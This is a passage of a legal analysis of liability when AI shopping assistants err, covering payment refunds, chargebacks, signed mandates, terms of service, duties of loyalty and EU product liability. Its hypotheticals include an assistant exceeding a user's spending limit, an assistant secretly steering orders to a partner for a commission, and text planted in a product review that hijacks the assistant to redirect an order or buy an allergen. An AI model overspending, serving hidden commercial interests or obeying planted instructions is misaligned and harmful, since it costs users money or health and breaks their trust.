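Version B, where the app reports $74 and the shop charges $214, is easier. If the order confirmation shows $74, the debit card payment is clearly incorrect. The Fair Credit Billing Act, the statute behind the credit card rules, likewise treats a charge in the wrong amount as a billing error. If the final receipt shows $214, the user has to rely on the earlier price, and the bank may not want to decide that dispute.

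Credit card users have a further right here. They can raise against the card issuer most of the claims they have against the shop, apart from tort claims. Several conditions apply:

- The user must first have tried to settle the matter with the shop.
- The purchase must have cost more than $50.
- It must have taken place in the user's home state or within 100 miles of home. State law decides where an online sale takes place.
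- The right covers only what the user has not yet paid off on that purchase.

Someone who pays the card bill in full each month can therefore lose this right before noticing the problem.

In version C, a command hidden in a product review makes the assistant send the order elsewhere. The user has the strongest claim to a refund in this version, because someone else committed fraud and the user received nothing. The CFPB treats a debit payment as unauthorised when a fraudster hacks into a company that holds the consumer's account information, or hacks the consumer's phone and uses its mobile wallet. Taking over an assistant with planted text looks a lot like hacking the phone. The bank could reply that the attacker never had the card or the login, and that the assistant paid using access the user had given it, much as a person might when tricked into sending money. Banks generally treat such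 payments as authorised.

The credit card comments are more favourable, because they cover anyone who obtained the card by fraud or "otherwise initiated the transaction" through fraud. Delivery to the wrong place is also a billing error, although the shop would point out that the order contained the new address. I expect a credit card user to win in version C and a debit card user to have to fight hard for a refund. Either may need to prove that the planted text existed, and the assistant maker may have the best evidence. The bank cannot summarily reject a dispute because the customer has bought from the shop before. The CFPB took action in 2019 against a financial institution that did so.

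If the assistant maker also supplied the payment method, it may have to investigate too. The CFPB counts a company as a financial institution under Regulation E if it issues a means of access and agrees with the consumer to provide electronic transfers, and a mobile wallet can qualify. An institution that investigates must look beyond the payment instruction if its own records could help resolve the claim. If a company runs both the wallet and the assistant, those records might include the user's request to the assistant, if the company kept it.

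### The European Union and the United Kingdom

Under the EU's second Payment Services Directive, adopted in 2015, a refund also depends on whether the payer consented. The bank must refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day, and the payer bears at most €50 unless they committed fraud or were grossly negligent. The bank must prove consent, and a record that somebody used the card isn't necessarily enough. The gross negligence rule is harsher on payers than American law. A bank might argue that a customer who gave an assistant free use of a card was grossly negligent, but courts would have to stretch the term to accept that argument if the assistant was a mainstream product used as its maker intended.

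The directive also requires strong customer authentication for many online payments. The payer confirms the payment with two independent proofs of identity, such as a phone and a fingerprint, and the approval is valid only for a specific amount and shop. If the grocery order requires this step, the user will see the €214 and can stop the payment. If the user approves it anyway, the payment is authorised. Small, low-risk and regular payments can be exempt, and these are the purchases people are most likely to leave to an assistant.

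European law has one refund right that comes close to covering version A. A payer has eight weeks to reclaim an authorised payment that went through the shop, as card payments do. The authorisation must not have specified the exact amount, and the amount must be more than the payer could reasonably have expected, given past spending and the circumstances. Hotel and car hire charges are the usual examples, but a user who normally spends €70, told the assistant to stay under €80 and was charged €214 seems to meet the second condition. If the assistant accepted the €214 checkout total on the user's behalf, though, the bank will say that the first condition is not met because the authorisation did specify the amount.

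The United Kingdom has kept similar rules, with a limit of £35 instead of €50. Section 75 of the Consumer Credit Act 1974 also makes credit card issuers liable for a shop's breach of contract, but only for items that cost more than £100, which rules out most groceries. Since October 2024, banks have had to reimburse many victims who were tricked into sending a bank transfer. That rule does not cover card payments, and it is unclear how it would apply if a fraudster deceived the assistant rather than its user. According to Farley's *Agentic commerce will be won on trust not automation*, UK Finance, the banks' trade body, has told the financial regulator that AI intermediaries could soon be buying things for consumers.

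The EU is replacing its 2015 directive with a Payment Services Regulation, on which Parliament and the Council reached a political agreement in November 2025. The regulation will apply only after a transition period, so the directive still governs purchases made in 2026. The main new refund right is for customers deceived by someone pretending to be their bank. That could help in version C if the planted text impersonated the bank, but it would not help in version A.

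### How a chargeback works

Banks do not usually keep the losses they refund. For card payments they can try to recover the money from the shop through a chargeback, a procedure that the card networks set by contract. It works roughly like this:

1. The customer complains to the bank that issued the card.
2. The bank chooses the category that fits, such as fraud, goods not received or goods not as described, and sends the claim through the card network.
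3. The shop's bank takes the money back from the shop, usually with a fee.
4. The shop accepts the loss or sends evidence, such as the order and proof of delivery.
5. If the two banks still disagree, the network decides, and the losing side usually pays another fee.

The shop bears the loss unless it contests the claim and wins. In fraud claims, however, the loss normally stays with the customer's bank if that bank confirmed the buyer's identity through 3-D Secure, the extra step in which the bank asks for a code or a fingerprint.

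None of the categories fits version A, because nobody committed fraud and the groceries matched their description. A shop with a clear order record should win if it contests the claim, but many shops may decide that $214 of food isn't worth the trouble, so some shops that did nothing wrong will bear the loss. Network rules can add to a customer's legal rights but cannot reduce them, so a bank may owe its customer a refund under federal law even if it fails to recover the money from the shop.

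### What a signed mandate proves

Most of these disputes depend on what the user allowed the assistant to buy. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) is an open standard meant to record this in digitally signed "mandates". If anyone alters a mandate later, the signature no longer matches.

When the user is present, the assistant puts together a basket, and the shop signs it to confirm that it will supply those goods. The user sees the final basket on a trusted surface, a screen the AI does not control, and approves it with a fingerprint or a similar check. The approval creates a checkout mandate, which goes to the shop as evidence in case of a dispute. A separate payment mandate can go to the card network and the bank.

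When the user will be absent, the assistant must first repeat back what it thinks the user wants, and the user approves that version. The checkout mandate then contains conditions, such as groceries from a particular shop for no more than $80 including delivery, instead of a basket. It stays open until the assistant finds a purchase that meets the conditions. A shop that is unsure what the user wants can require the user to confirm.

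With a mandate like that, version A should never reach the bank, because a $214 basket does not meet the conditions. The shop's payment processor is supposed to check that the payment credential covers this particular checkout. A changed delivery address, as in version C, would be harder to catch if the mandate listed only goods and a price.

The mandate proves that someone using the user's credentials approved a particular text, but not that the assistant understood the user. Suppose the user says "eighty", the assistant writes $800, and the user approves it in a hurry. The signature on the $800 limit is genuine. The repeat-back step is meant to catch this error, but people often approve things without reading them. A signed mandate could even leave the user worse off in a dispute than having no record, because it gives the bank and the shop good evidence that the user agreed.

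Aashis Luitel, who teaches artificial intelligence at the University of the Cumberlands, proposes a partial remedy in *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026). The assistant's provider would keep the user's original words next to the structured version, so that an investigator could compare them. In his example, a user asks an assistant to find a shirt for under $30 but not to buy it, and the assistant buys it. The shop, the assistant's provider and the payment service may each have accurate records, but nothing links the charge to the instruction. AP2 supplies some of those links, but Luitel points out that it does not decide who bears the loss or how long each company must keep its records. Its designers aimed only to provide evidence that would help the payment networks work out their own liability rules.

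### American Express's promise

American Express has gone further and offered to pay. On April 14, 2026, it announced that it would protect cardholders from mistakes made by registered AI assistants. American Express' *The next generation of commerce* sets out the conditions:

- The user must pay with an American credit card that American Express issued.
- The assistant must be registered with American Express and use its developer tools.
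- The assistant must have sent American Express a statement of what the user wanted, which the user has authenticated.
- The purchase must differ from that statement.
- The user must first have started a return with the shop, where a return is possible.

The protection would cover the full price and other reasonable costs resulting from the error. It may not apply if nobody can verify what the user wanted, as with a request for the "best" product. In version A, a recorded limit of $80 is easy to check, but "my usual groceries" is less clear, so a user who got the wrong brand of coffee might have more trouble getting a refund than one whose assistant overspent.

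The protection was not yet in force in May 2026. American Express said it would offer the protection "in the future", and still had to publish the full terms and the list of registered assistants. The specification for registering an assistant was also unfinished. The company reserves the right to change the terms at any time.

The conditions also limit which assistants could qualify. An assistant that uses screen control to tap through a shop's checkout with the card on file sends American Express no information about the user's intentions, so its mistakes would not be covered. American Express lists Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, among others, as supporters, but not Apple.

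The company's reasons are commercial. Luke Gebb, its head of global innovation, said in *American Express releases tools to build AI payments* (Kubinec, 2026) that assistants will improve and that customers who trust them will spend more on its network. He also admitted that there had probably been as many press releases about AI shopping as transactions. American Express told American Banker, in *Amex tries to 'grease the skids' for agentic commerce*, that it had completed "thousands" of test payments, a tiny number for a card network. It can make such a promise more easily than Visa or Mastercard could because it issues cards as well as running the network, so it doesn't have to persuade thousands of other banks to go along.

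### What Visa and Mastercard have built

Visa and Mastercard have so far concentrated on identifying assistants and recording what users want, Visa through its Trusted Agent Protocol and Mastercard through Verifiable Intent. On September 10, 2026, they and the payments company Ant International announced a common framework called Know Your Agent, intended to trace who operates an assistant and to monitor its transactions, Forkast reported. Each company will still verify assistants and make decisions in its own way, according to Electronic Payments International.

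EMVCo, which sets the technical standards for card payments, published a draft framework for AI payments the same month. Digital Transactions' *EMVCo's Effort to Reinforce Trust in Card-Based Agentic Commerce* (2026) reports that the draft focuses on cases where a user's intent has to last over time, and that EMVCo was collecting comments until the end of September. Better identification would let banks tell an assistant's payment from the customer's own, but they would still have to decide whether to refund an order they know Siri placed.

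### The banks and their critics

If a user authorises an AI assistant to buy things and it misunderstands a request, the user may have to pay the charges, according to KSL's account of the position of a group of global banks (*Your AI can shop for you*). The group, which included Bank of America, Capital One and ING, published principles for shopping with AI in September 2026 and warned about the risks. The banks doubted whether consumers can trust these assistants to act in their interest, according to PYMNTS's *Banks Say Consumers Unsure AI Agents Are on Their Side* (2026), and told consumers to be careful about the permissions they give.

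There are decent reasons for that position. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers' Instructions* (2026), a report on a banking conference in November, notes that a bank can see what the assistant spent but not what the user asked for. The user chose the assistant, while the bank may have no contract with its maker and no easy way to recover the money. A general refund policy would also tempt people who had changed their minds to blame the software. Mastercard reports that most financial institutions expect fraud to increase significantly as AI shopping grows, and Law360 reports that some major banks are trying to keep assistants out of customer accounts.

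The opposing view is that the user is badly placed to prevent the error. At the same conference, an enforcement attorney from New York said that AI providers should bear the losses when their software exceeds its instructions. The bank would then pay nothing, or could at least recover the money from the provider. Consumer groups such as the National Consumer Law Center made a related argument about payment-app scams long before AI assistants could shop. They want banks to refund customers who were tricked into sending money, partly because a company that has to pay for losses will work harder to prevent them. This argument applies well to version C, where banks and assistant makers can look for patterns that no single customer would notice. It is weaker for version A, because a bank can do little about a misunderstanding between a user and an assistant unless the bank receives the user's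 limit.

The industry has asked for clarification more than for new law. The Consumer Bankers Association's *CBA Releases White Paper Examining Agentic AI* announced a paper that identifies possible gaps in how the two main payment statutes apply to assistants but does not call for immediate regulation. In June 2026 Paige Pidano Paridon of the Bank Policy Institute, which represents large banks, told members of Congress that they and the regulators should consider what happens when an assistant makes a payment without authority (Office of Rep. Bill Foster, *AI agents raise new questions around liability and consumer protection*, 2026). GLEIF (2026), the foundation behind a global system of company identifiers, thinks existing law can already allocate liability but that reliable proof of who authorised what is missing. GLEIF works on proof of identity, so it has an interest in that conclusion.

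Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act, introduced in July 2026, would generally require assistants that act for users to keep real-time records of what they do. It would also direct the National Institute of Standards and Technology to find or develop ways to verify that a user delegated authority. Luitel notes that the bill would not expressly require records that can be linked across the companies involved in a purchase.

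Meanwhile, some banks have tried to settle the question in their customer terms. In December 2026 California was examining whether major banks unfairly shift losses to customers who let AI agents into their accounts, according to PYMNTS's *California Scrutinizes Bank Terms That Put AI Agent Losses on Customers* (2026). For debit cards and bank transfers, such a term can have less effect than it appears to. If a payment is unauthorised under Regulation E, as a user would argue in version C, the bank cannot use its terms to avoid refunding it. In version A the bank hardly needs the term, because the regulation already leaves the loss with the user.

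## What does the assistant's maker owe the user, and can its terms say otherwise?

If the bank refuses a refund, the user may turn to the company whose software ignored the $80 limit. In the United States, that company usually owes the user little more than its terms of service promise, and those terms tend to promise almost nothing. In the EU and the United Kingdom, the law gives consumers minimum protections that a company's terms cannot remove. A person who did the same shopping for the user would owe them more than the company does in any of these places.

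### What a human shopper would owe

Agency law also sets out what an agent owes the principal, even if nobody wrote it down. The duties in the Restatement (Third) of Agency include these:

- Loyalty: the agent must act for the principal's benefit in everything connected with the task, and may not take money from the other side without the principal's consent.
- Obedience: the agent must stay within the authority given and follow lawful instructions.
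- Care: the agent must show the skill and diligence that agents normally show in similar work.
- Disclosure: the agent must tell the principal about facts that matter to the task, including conflicts of interest.

In *AI Agents and the Law*, Mark Riedl and Deven Desai of the Georgia Institute of Technology give an example of disobedience in which a principal allows an agent to spend up to $100 on a courier and the agent spends $150. If the agent exceeded its authority, it has to pay the $50 difference. By the same rule, a human shopper who spent $214 against an $80 limit would owe the user $134.

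### The dearer shop that pays a commission

Loyalty matters even when the assistant does exactly what the user asked. Suppose two shops can deliver the usual groceries tonight. One would charge $72. The other would charge $79 and pays the assistant's maker a 5% commission. The assistant orders from the second shop. The total is under $80 and the food arrives, but the user never learns that the same groceries were available for $7 less.

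A human agent who did this in secret would have breached the duty of loyalty. The principal could claim the $7 and usually the $3.95 commission too, because an agent may not keep a hidden profit even if the principal lost nothing.

Riedl and Desai describe a similar case, in which an assistant buys an item at $450 instead of $425 because its maker has a deal with the seller. AI companies train their models to be helpful, honest and harmless, but this assistant was helpful and did no obvious harm, so that training doesn't clearly rule the choice out. The company that deploys a model can also give it standing instructions that the user never sees. In February 2025, OpenAI's published rules for its models ranked such instructions above the user's. Even without a commission, an assistant might pick a more expensive seller because the seller campaigns against animal cruelty and the model's training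 favours that cause, though the user didn't ask for that.

A company can also favour its own business. *Designing Loyalty*, a Stanford University policy brief (Genasci Smith, Wu and King, 2026), gives the example of Amazon, whose assistant can buy from other companies' websites without the customer leaving Amazon's app. In May 2026 Amazon made this feature part of "Alexa for Shopping", which also draws on the customer's shopping history. Amazon has an obvious reason to steer people towards its own products and its advertisers, and it doesn't tell them how the assistant weighs the alternatives. The brief offers no evidence that Amazon has steered anyone, but a customer would have no easy way to find out.

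OpenAI now sells advertising. Its *Advertising Terms* require an intermediary that manages campaigns for an advertiser to comply with any applicable fiduciary duties, which are duties of loyalty to someone who relies on it. OpenAI's consumer terms contain no promise of loyalty to the person who asks ChatGPT to shop.

### Should the maker owe the same duties?

The argument for such duties starts from the fact that the company invites people to hand over a task, along with their logins and perhaps their card, and its software then chooses among sellers out of their sight. Greenwood, in *Defining ‘Loyalty’ for AI Agents*, imagines a man called Bob who asks for the best dishwasher for his needs and budget. A loyal assistant would compare machines by Bob's criteria. The article comes from Consumer Reports, a consumer organisation that runs a joint project on the subject with Stanford researchers.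 According to Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Loyal Agents*, the project is mainly concerned about assistants tuned to serve sellers, platforms or hidden incentives, and it plans an open rating service for assistants. Consumer Reports' *Engineering “Loyalty By Design” In Agentic Systems* includes resistance to hidden kickbacks in its definition of loyalty.

Telling users about the commission would help, but Genasci Smith and her colleagues doubt that it is enough, because users can't judge a conflict of interest without seeing the options that the assistant rejected. They want the law to make the companies behind assistants fiduciaries, with four obligations:

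- to disclose commercial relationships, such as referral fees, that could influence the assistant
- not to steer users to their own products or partners in ways that materially undermine the users' interests
- to use the data they collect only for the task, unless the user gives informed consent to something else
- to get the user's consent before certain high-stakes actions

The duty would fall on the company, since software has no money to pay a judgment. It would apply first to health care and finance, so a grocery shopper would not benefit initially.

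They also think that American courts are unlikely to impose this duty without a new statute, because agency requires the principal to control the agent's actions. That requirement may be easier to meet than it looks. It is often enough that the principal can give instructions along the way, and a user who can stop or redirect an assistant has some of that power. The other requirement, that the agent agree to act for the principal, is harder to meet, and companies can write their terms to avoid any such agreement. But courts look at what a company does as well as what it calls itself. A maker that runs the whole checkout on its own servers looks more like an agent than one whose software fills in a form on the user's phone.

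Opponents of a duty of loyalty argue from the same facts that the maker is only selling a tool. The user decides what to do with it, and the maker gives no personal advice. Price-comparison sites have taken commissions for years without becoming fiduciaries. The maker also cannot know what is best for each user. One shopper may prefer the $79 basket because it comes an hour earlier, and if every more expensive choice counted as disloyal, companies would face claims over ordinary guesses. Loyalty is also difficult to test. Loyal Agents' *Loyal Agent Evals*, an early evaluation that used 47 hand-picked scenarios and a stand-in assistant, found a tension between carrying out a task faithfully and staying within its scope.

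Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), a law firm, adds that fiduciary duties could strain companies that depend on advertising and push them towards subscriptions. Some users would prefer a free assistant supported by ads.

In *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence*, Burgess (2026) uses a theory about cooperation between independent parties to argue that a user who accepts the terms becomes responsible for safe use, while the provider remains responsible only for serious bugs. But he also holds that the owner of an AI agent is ultimately responsible for it, so his theory only partly supports the maker's position.

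The objection about unknown interests is a convincing argument against a duty to find each user the best deal, but a weak one against a ban on undisclosed commissions, because a company always knows which shops pay it.

Senator Mark Warner's bill, the U.S. Senate's *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026), would go further than such a ban. The June discussion draft would forbid an assistant to benefit itself to the user's detriment, which seems to cover the $79 basket. It would also forbid actions "inconsistent with the directions or reasonable expectations of the user", which covers the $214 order. Companies could not avoid these duties through their terms or user consent.

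The bill's remedies are weaker. A maker would have to take reasonable measures to make its assistants comply, and it would be responsible for their breaches when they form a pattern. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main American consumer protection agency, would enforce the duties and count each affected user separately when setting fines. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that the bill does not settle who bears the loss when an assistant makes a mistake, so the shopper might still not get the $134 back. The bill is before the Senate Commerce Committee, and for now users have only general law and the terms they accepted.

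### What the terms provide

OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on November 13, contain the most explicit clause on assistants' actions. According to ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes to companies' terms, the clause was added between September 11 and mid-October. Section 14 covers features that act for the user, including the agents that OpenAI calls "dots". Users are responsible for these agents' actions and purchases. They must also set clear instructions and suitable limits, review the agents' actions, monitor their own accounts, and promptly report errors to the bank or payment provider. The section contains no promise that the assistant will ask before it buys something.

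The shopper in version A set a clear limit, and the assistant broke it. OpenAI could at most argue that the shopper should have reviewed the order, which is fair only if the assistant showed the order in time. Reporting the error to the bank will often achieve nothing, because the purchase counts as authorised.

OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), which apply outside Europe, offer the service "as is", without any guarantee of quality, and cap what OpenAI has to pay. Someone who has paid $20 a month for a year could recover up to $240, more than the $134 lost in version A, while a free user could recover at most $100. But without a guarantee to rely on, users would have to show that OpenAI broke some other promise or duty to recover anything, and OpenAI could argue that the extra spending was an indirect loss, which the terms exclude altogether.

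Other companies take a similar approach. Anthropic makes users of its assistant Claude responsible for all "Actions", its term for steps the service takes on their behalf. Perplexity's users must indemnify the company, or cover its losses from certain claims, according to a summary by ConductAtlas. The January version of Perplexity's *Terms of Service* (2026), since revised, let users opt out of arbitration, a private procedure that replaces a court case. Perplexity's Comet has additional terms. The company's chief executive has said that Comet asks for permission before it transacts for a user, LatestLY reported. That statement describes how the product works, and a user who sued because Comet hadn't asked for permission would need to find the promise in the contract.

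*Terms of (Ab)Use* (Pandit, Blankvoort and colleagues, 2026) compares the terms that six AI services offered to consumers in the EU on November 6, 2025. Two readers checked each service's terms against 59 questions. All six services made the user solely responsible for what the AI produced, and none accepted liability for it or explained how a user could control it. The study covered chat services, not shopping, but OpenAI's newer clause extends the same approach to the AI's actions.

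| Assistant | Who is responsible, and what the user checks | Limit on the maker's liability | Arbitration | Version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT outside Europe | The user, who must set limits and review actions | $100 or 12 months' fees, whichever is greater | Yes, unless the user opts out within 30 days; small claims court stays open | Service terms of November 13, 2026; terms of use of January 1, 2026 |
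| ChatGPT in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK | The same clause, but OpenAI also promises reasonable skill and care | No cap for consumers | No; local courts | Service terms of November 13, 2026; Europe terms undated |
| Perplexity, including Comet | The user indemnifies Perplexity; Comet asks before it buys, according to the chief executive | $100 or six months' fees | Yes, with a right to opt out | Opt-out from the terms of January 23, 2026; the rest from an undated summary |
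| Gemini | The user, according to Google's help page; Google designed Gemini to ask before purchases | In the EU, Google accepts no liability for outputs | No restriction for EU consumers | Help page undated; EU terms as of November 6, 2025 |
| Claude | The user, for all actions | In the EU, Anthropic accepts no liability for outputs | No restriction for EU consumers | Clause on actions undated; EU terms as of November 6, 2025 |

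### What an American court might refuse to enforce

American courts can refuse to enforce an unconscionable contract term. California law governs OpenAI's terms outside Europe, and California courts require both an unfair process, such as a standard form that the customer must take or leave, and a grossly one-sided result. The stronger the evidence of one, the less they need of the other. A user can easily show that nobody negotiated the terms. The one-sided result is harder to show, because courts routinely uphold caps on financial losses, especially for a cheap or free service. Courts would probably enforce the "as is" clause and the $100 cap in an ordinary dispute over a misread grocery order.

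The clause that makes users responsible for their agents' actions is more open to challenge. California courts generally expect a company that wants to escape liability for its own carelessness to say so clearly, and section 14 doesn't mention OpenAI's carelessness. But even if a user wins that argument, the claim may still fail because the extra $134 is pure economic loss.

The maker's terms could protect it less if it took a hidden commission. Section 1668 of California's Civil Code prevents a company from using a contract to escape responsibility for its own fraud or willful injury. In 2025 the state's Supreme Court held, in New England Country Foods v. VanLaw Food Products, that a cap on damages for willful injury is also invalid. Users who proved deliberate deception could therefore claim more than $100. But silence usually counts as fraud only if there was a duty to speak. A person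 who shops on someone's behalf has that duty and a seller of software generally does not, so the user's claim may depend on whether the maker counts as an agent.

If the maker is legally the user's agent, a vague sentence in its terms about payments from merchants may not protect it. Under the Restatement, a principal's consent to a conflict of interest is generally valid only if the agent has disclosed the important facts and the consent covers a particular transaction or type of transaction. A broad advance waiver of loyalty is unlikely to bind the user.

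Arbitration clauses are harder to challenge. In AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion (2011), the US Supreme Court held that federal law overrode a California rule against consumer arbitration clauses that ban class actions. OpenAI's clause also bans class actions, and its 30-day opt-out makes it easier to defend, since federal courts in California have treated a real chance to opt out as good evidence that the process was fair.

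The rules for large groups of claims may be the weakest part of OpenAI's arbitration terms. When 25 or more people with the same lawyers bring similar claims within 90 days, the terms group the claims into batches of up to 50, each with one arbitrator and one hearing. In Heckman v. Live Nation (2024), a federal appeals court refused to enforce Ticketmaster's rules for mass arbitration, partly because decisions in a few early cases would govern people who had no say in them. OpenAI's batching rules don't give early decisions that effect.

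Small claims court is the obvious route for a loss of $134, and OpenAI's terms allow it. Hardly anyone would sue over $7. A million baskets overpriced by $7 each would cost shoppers $7 million, but few would know they had lost anything, and those who did could not sue together. For these reasons, Genasci Smith and her colleagues think that private lawsuits are not enough. The FTC can act against unfair or deceptive practices even when users have agreed to arbitrate. Its endorsement guidelines already call for companies to disclose connections that might affect a recommendation's credibility. But its 2024 cases against AI companies concerned exaggerated marketing, and it is unclear how it would treat an assistant that favours its maker's partners.

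### The European Union

One of the two main directives here is the EU's Unfair Contract Terms Directive of 1993. Under it, a standard term does not bind a consumer if, contrary to good faith, it creates a significant imbalance to the consumer's disadvantage. The rest of the contract usually remains binding. The directive lists terms that may be unfair, including ones that inappropriately limit a consumer's rights when the company performs badly and ones that force disputes into arbitration outside the ordinary legal rules. A company would therefore have difficulty enforcing an American-style $100 liability cap or compulsory arbitration clause against a consumer in France.

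The Digital Content Directive of 2019 sets a guarantee for digital services that people pay for and many that they get in exchange for personal data. The service must match its contract and perform as well as consumers can reasonably expect, taking account of the company's advertising. A company can fall below that standard only if it told the consumer about the specific shortcoming and the consumer expressly and separately accepted it. A sentence in the terms warning that AI makes mistakes does not meet that condition. For a continuing service, the company must also prove that the service met the standard at the time in question.

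A single misread order might not breach the guarantee, since consumers know that these assistants make errors. It is harder to argue that an assistant meets the guarantee if it cannot compare a total with a stated limit. The remedies for a breach are a repair, a lower subscription price or an end to the contract. Each country's law on damages determines whether the user can recover the lost €134.

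OpenAI accepts much of this in its *Europe Terms of Use*. It promises reasonable skill and care, leaves disputes to the consumer's local courts and does not exclude liability where the law forbids it. But the service terms, including section 14, are also part of the European contract and prevail if the two documents conflict. OpenAI could argue that a user who is responsible for everything an agent does cannot complain that OpenAI was careless.

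Section 14, read that way, seems the least likely of these clauses to be upheld. European courts must interpret unclear consumer terms in the consumer's favour, and a company cannot contract out of the guarantee. Pandit and colleagues argue that making users liable for outputs is unfair because the provider chooses the model and adds hidden instructions, while the user can only change the request. OpenAI would answer that the user chose to let the agent act unattended. A court could accept both points by reading section 14 to mean only that, between the user and the shop, the order counts as the user's.

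DeepSeek's clause is easier to challenge. Pandit and colleagues found that the Chinese company's terms applied only Chinese law, wherever the consumer lived. The EU's Court of Justice held in 2016, in a case about Amazon's terms, that such a clause is unfair if it misleads consumers into thinking they have lost the protection of their own country's law.

EU law already partly covers commissions. It bans companies from giving consumers search results without clearly disclosing that someone paid for a higher place. The maker of the assistant that chose the $79 basket might argue that it showed no search results, only a finished order. It would be odd if hiding the results made the practice lawful, but the ban was written for lists on a screen.

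### The United Kingdom

The UK's Consumer Rights Act 2015 contains a very similar fairness test. A company that supplies a service to a consumer must use reasonable care and skill, and it cannot exclude that duty or cap its liability below the price the consumer paid. Digital content must be of satisfactory quality and fit for its purpose, but those rules mostly apply only if the consumer paid, so people who use a free assistant have less protection than in the EU. Since April 2025 the Competition and Markets Authority, the consumer regulator, has been able to decide that a company has broken consumer law and fine it up to 10% of worldwide turnover without first going to court.

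### Rulings so far

No court or regulator appears to have ruled yet on a clause that makes users responsible for an AI assistant's actions. OpenAI's clause is only a few months old. Courts have ruled on comparable terms for older online services. In 2019, a Paris court struck out 38 clauses that Google had used for its social network Google+, after the consumer group UFC-Que Choisir sued. California's examination of bank terms that hold customers responsible for assistants' mistakes covers the banks, not the assistant makers.

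The first ruling on such terms may well come from Europe, where consumer groups can challenge standard terms without waiting for a customer to suffer a large loss. In the United States, most disputes over small losses will end in a refund, a small claims hearing or private arbitration, none of which sets a precedent.

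## When is a faulty assistant a defective product?

In version D of the grocery order, the assistant ignores the record of the user's nut allergy and buys muesli with hazelnuts, and the user eats some and ends up in hospital. The assistant maker's terms of service matter much less here. Liability for defective products is strict in Europe and, for the most part, in the United States, and a disclaimer generally doesn't defeat an injured person's claim. The hard part for the user is showing that an assistant is a product, and that the defect was in the assistant rather than in the model or app it was working with.

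### What counts as a product in the EU

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), usually called the Product Liability Directive, replaces a 1985 law and covers products placed on the market on or after December 9, 2026. The 1985 law still governs earlier products, and lawyers never fully settled whether it covered software.

Under the new directive, software is a product whether it runs on the user's phone or on the company's servers, and whether or not the user pays for it. The developer of an AI system counts as its manufacturer. Free and open-source software is exempt if nobody develops or supplies it commercially, but a company that builds such software into a commercial product is liable for defects in that software.

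An assistant released in September 2026 seems to fall under the old law at first, but an update that substantially modifies it can bring it under the new law. Unless a product safety rule sets its own threshold, a modification is substantial if it changes what the product does in a way the maker's first risk assessment didn't foresee, and also changes or increases the danger. Continuous learning can have the same effect. Makers update their assistants often, so the parties may well argue about which version was running on the day of the injury. If Apple brings its new Siri to iPhones in the EU after December 8, the new law will probably apply.

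Information is not a product. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice decided a case under the old directive about an Austrian newspaper that had told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours, when it should have said minutes. A reader who followed the advice was hurt, but the court held that the newspaper was not a defective product. The maker of an assistant might use this case if the assistant had only told the user, wrongly, that the muesli was free of nuts. The case would help less in version D, where the software placed the order itself. The recitals, the explanatory notes at the start of the new directive, give software's ability to cause damage "through its execution" as a reason for covering it.

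### Components and connected services

The manufacturer of a finished product is also liable for defective components that it built in or allowed others to connect. Components include digital services that the product needs to perform one of its functions. One example in the recitals is a voice-assistant service for controlling products. A phone maker is therefore liable for defects in the cloud service behind its own assistant, and an oven maker may be liable for defects in another company's voice assistant if the oven maker approved the connection.

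A manufacturer doesn't consent to a connection merely by making it technically possible, recommending certain brands or failing to forbid it. This limit will matter for assistants that work with thousands of apps.

### The test of defect

A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The test is what the public at large can expect, so a user's unusual trust in Siri makes no difference. Courts must consider all the circumstances, and several of those listed in Article 7 suit assistants well:

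- How the maker presents the product. An assistant advertised as knowing the user's notes and health records raises expectations.
- Its reasonably foreseeable use, which includes some misuse, such as a lapse of concentration by someone operating a machine. A user who approves a basket without reading it is behaving quite predictably.
- Its ability to learn after sale. A maker that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable when that behaviour causes harm.
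- The foreseeable effect of other products that people will use with it. For an assistant, these include the apps.
- Relevant safety requirements, including those on cybersecurity.

A warning cannot make an otherwise defective product safe. Google's warning that Gemini may misunderstand would be a poor defense if Gemini ordered hazelnuts for a user whose hazelnut allergy it had on record.

The user in version D has a good but not certain case. People can fairly expect an assistant to use information that its maker encouraged them to give it. The maker could reply that it keeps health records out of shopping tasks to protect privacy, and that people with allergies read labels. The user also can't win just by showing that a rival's assistant checks for allergens, because the existence of a better product does not by itself prove a defect.

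A manufacturer can escape liability by proving that, given the state of scientific knowledge, nobody could have discovered the defect. This defence would probably not help with planted instructions, because the problem is well known, though unsolved. The manufacturer would have to argue instead that the public cannot yet expect an assistant to resist every such attack.

### Evidence and presumptions

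To get evidence from the maker, the user must first present enough facts to make the claim plausible. The order, the allergy record and a hospital report would probably be enough. The court must then require the maker to disclose relevant evidence, but only what is necessary and proportionate, and it must protect trade secrets. It can also require the maker to present the evidence in a form people can understand, and the maker may have to compile new documents. The maker can also request evidence from the user, such as the conversation history on the phone.

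A company can disclose only the evidence it has. Apple would have design documents and test results, but it might have no record of that evening's conversation with Siri. A missing log creates a presumption of defect only if the law required the product to keep one.

The user still has to prove the damage, the defect and the link between them. A court must presume a defect in any of these situations:

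- The company fails to disclose the evidence it should.
- The product breaks a mandatory safety rule intended to prevent this kind of damage.
- The damage came from an obvious malfunction in ordinary use. The recitals give the example of a glass bottle that explodes.

Once the user has established a defect, the court presumes that it caused the damage if the damage is typical of that defect.

Another presumption will probably matter most in AI cases. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure, the court presumes a defect, or its link to the damage, once the user shows that it is likely. The recitals list machine learning as a source of such complexity, and the user does not have to explain how the model works. The company can rebut every presumption.

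### Who pays, and for what

If several companies are liable for the same damage, the user can claim the full amount from any of them and leave them to divide the cost. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, its importer and its authorised representative in the EU are liable as well. The user has three years to sue from the day he or she learned, or should have learned, of the damage, the defect and the company responsible. The right to sue usually expires ten years after the product went on the market.

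An attacker's involvement does not reduce what the manufacturer owes. Suppose text planted in a product review made the assistant replace an allergic user's usual muesli with one containing hazelnuts. If the assistant was defective because it was too easy to manipulate, the manufacturer would owe the user full compensation. The user's own carelessness can reduce that amount, and the manufacturer would certainly argue that the user should have read the label.

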